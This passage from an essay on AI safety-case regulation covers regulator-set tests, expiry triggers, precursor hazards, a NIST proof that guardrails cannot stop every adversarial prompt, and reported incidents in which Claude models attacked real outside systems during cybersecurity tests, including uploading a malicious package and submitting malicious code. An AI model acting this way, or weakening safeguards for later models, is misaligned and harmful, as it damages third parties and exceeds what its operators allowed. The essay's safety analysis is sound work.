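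The regulator should prescribe the format of the hazard log, the records that companies must keep and a minimum set of tests, but not the safety argument. A company would have to pass the tests to release a model, but passing would not be enough. If it were, companies would have a strong incentive to train their models specifically to pass them.

The regulator also needs a quick way to change fixed tests. The Ministry of Defence has issued four revisions of its main safety volume since 2007, about one every four years. That may be fast enough for ships, but a hacking test for AI could become useless within months. The regulator could put the tests in a separate document that its specialists can revise without changing the underlying rule. It could also borrow the ministry's provision for alternatives, which would let a developer propose a better test and explain why it serves the same purpose.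 The regulator would have to examine those explanations, so it would save less staff time if many companies asked for exceptions.

### Updating and expiry

Some critics of safety cases think the method lets developers stop looking for problems. Bowen and colleagues read a 1997 British defence standard as allowing testing to stop once a developer had made a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, because safety evaluation continues until a system is retired. But engineers have recognised the danger for years. In 2008 Tim Kelly criticised "safety case shelf-ware", meaning cases that people finish and then ignore.

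One remedy is to give the safety case an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a "deployment window". Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its dangerous capability levels, on the assumption that no dangerous successor will follow a model below the alert threshold before the next regular tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a case remains valid.

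An expiry date alone is not enough. Suppose a smaller model still relies on an inability argument, novices using it solve 8 of 40 exercises at launch, and the danger level is 20. If better tools raise the score by two a month, it will reach 16 after four months, so a four-month expiry date leaves some margin. But one new tool could raise the score by 12 in a week. The company therefore also needs a trigger, such as a score of 12, and has to retest whenever an important tool appears.

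The company must decide in advance what happens when a case expires. If the model stays on sale while staff write a new case, expiry may have no more effect than an open entry in the Osprey's log. A better default is to let only verified users access the model until someone approves the new case.

The developer should also carry unresolved hazards from earlier models into a new model's hazard log and examine them again. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe "precursor" pathways, in which one model weakens the safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. The combined risk could therefore grow even if each model had a valid safety case of its own.

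#### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, meaning an input written to make a model break its rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding axioms can settle some of these, but others remain. In Vassilev's version, guardrails take the place of axioms, and the prompts that evade them correspond to the statements that remain unprovable.

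NIST concludes that developers should abandon "one and done" security. Red teams should keep looking for new ways past the guardrails, and developers should update the guardrails in response. They should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new method too expensive for attackers.

The proof rules out one claim that a company might want to make in a safety case for H1, that nobody can ever get past the filter. The company has to make a claim instead about how hard it is to get past the filter, how much damage could follow, or how quickly it would respond. The proof concerns guardrails, not safety cases, and it doesn't show that these methods are easy to find or tell attackers how to find them.

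Response time is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose someone finds a new way past the filter every 30 days, and staff take three days to discover and block it. The filter is then open to a known attack about 10% of the time. If staff respond in 12 hours, the figure falls below 2%. The safety case could set a limit and lapse if monitoring shows the company has exceeded it. The figure would still leave out methods the company never discovers, so the red team would have to keep looking for those.

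### The Claude testing incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

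A safety case that covered only release would have missed this hazard, because the harm happened during testing. MIL-STD-882E covers tests as well as service. A hazard log for the tests could have listed "A model under test attacks a real system." The strongest control would be to run the tests on a network with no outside connection. Telling the model that it is in a simulation does not control this hazard, and may give the model less reason to be careful.

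The log would also require someone to verify the control. Before each test, an engineer could try to reach an outside address from inside the test network. That check would probably have caught a connection that was already open, but it could have missed one that opened later or used a route the engineer did not try.

A safety argument for the test would have depended on the assumption that the model could not reach a real system. Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to record their assumptions about connected systems, and a reviewer who saw this assumption could have asked for proof. The reviewer might also have asked what the model would do if the isolation failed. If the answer was that the model would notice and stop, testers could have checked this by planting realistic signs of a live system inside a sealed network.

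Correcting the instructions might not have been enough. In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. An argument that relied on isolation would therefore have been safer than one that relied on the model's restraint.

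The failed assumption is easy to pick out now, but before the tests a team might have listed 50 assumptions without knowing which would fail. A fairer standard is whether competent staff would have checked this one anyway. They probably would have checked network isolation, because the safety of the whole test depended on it and a basic check takes minutes. The case for testing the model's restraint in advance is weaker, since that would have taken more work and staff may have trusted the isolation.

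Writing the assumption down would not have been enough either. Staff could have taken isolation for granted and never checked it again, much as the Nimrod's engineers considered their aircraft "safe anyway". An engineer could also have rated the hazard "Improbable" and not examined it further. The Ministry of Defence concedes that its system of recorded assumptions "will not be infallible".

The disclosure dates do not establish when Anthropic's staff learned of each incident, so the number of incidents alone does not show that Anthropic ignored a warning. Once staff had confirmed the first incident, however, a closed-loop log should have led them to recheck every similar test. Other developers should add the hazard to their own logs. Meta confirmed a similar break-in during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

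The incidents are also evidence against any claim that these models attack only authorised targets. Fixing the test network would not restore that claim, because customers may deliberately connect the same models to real systems.
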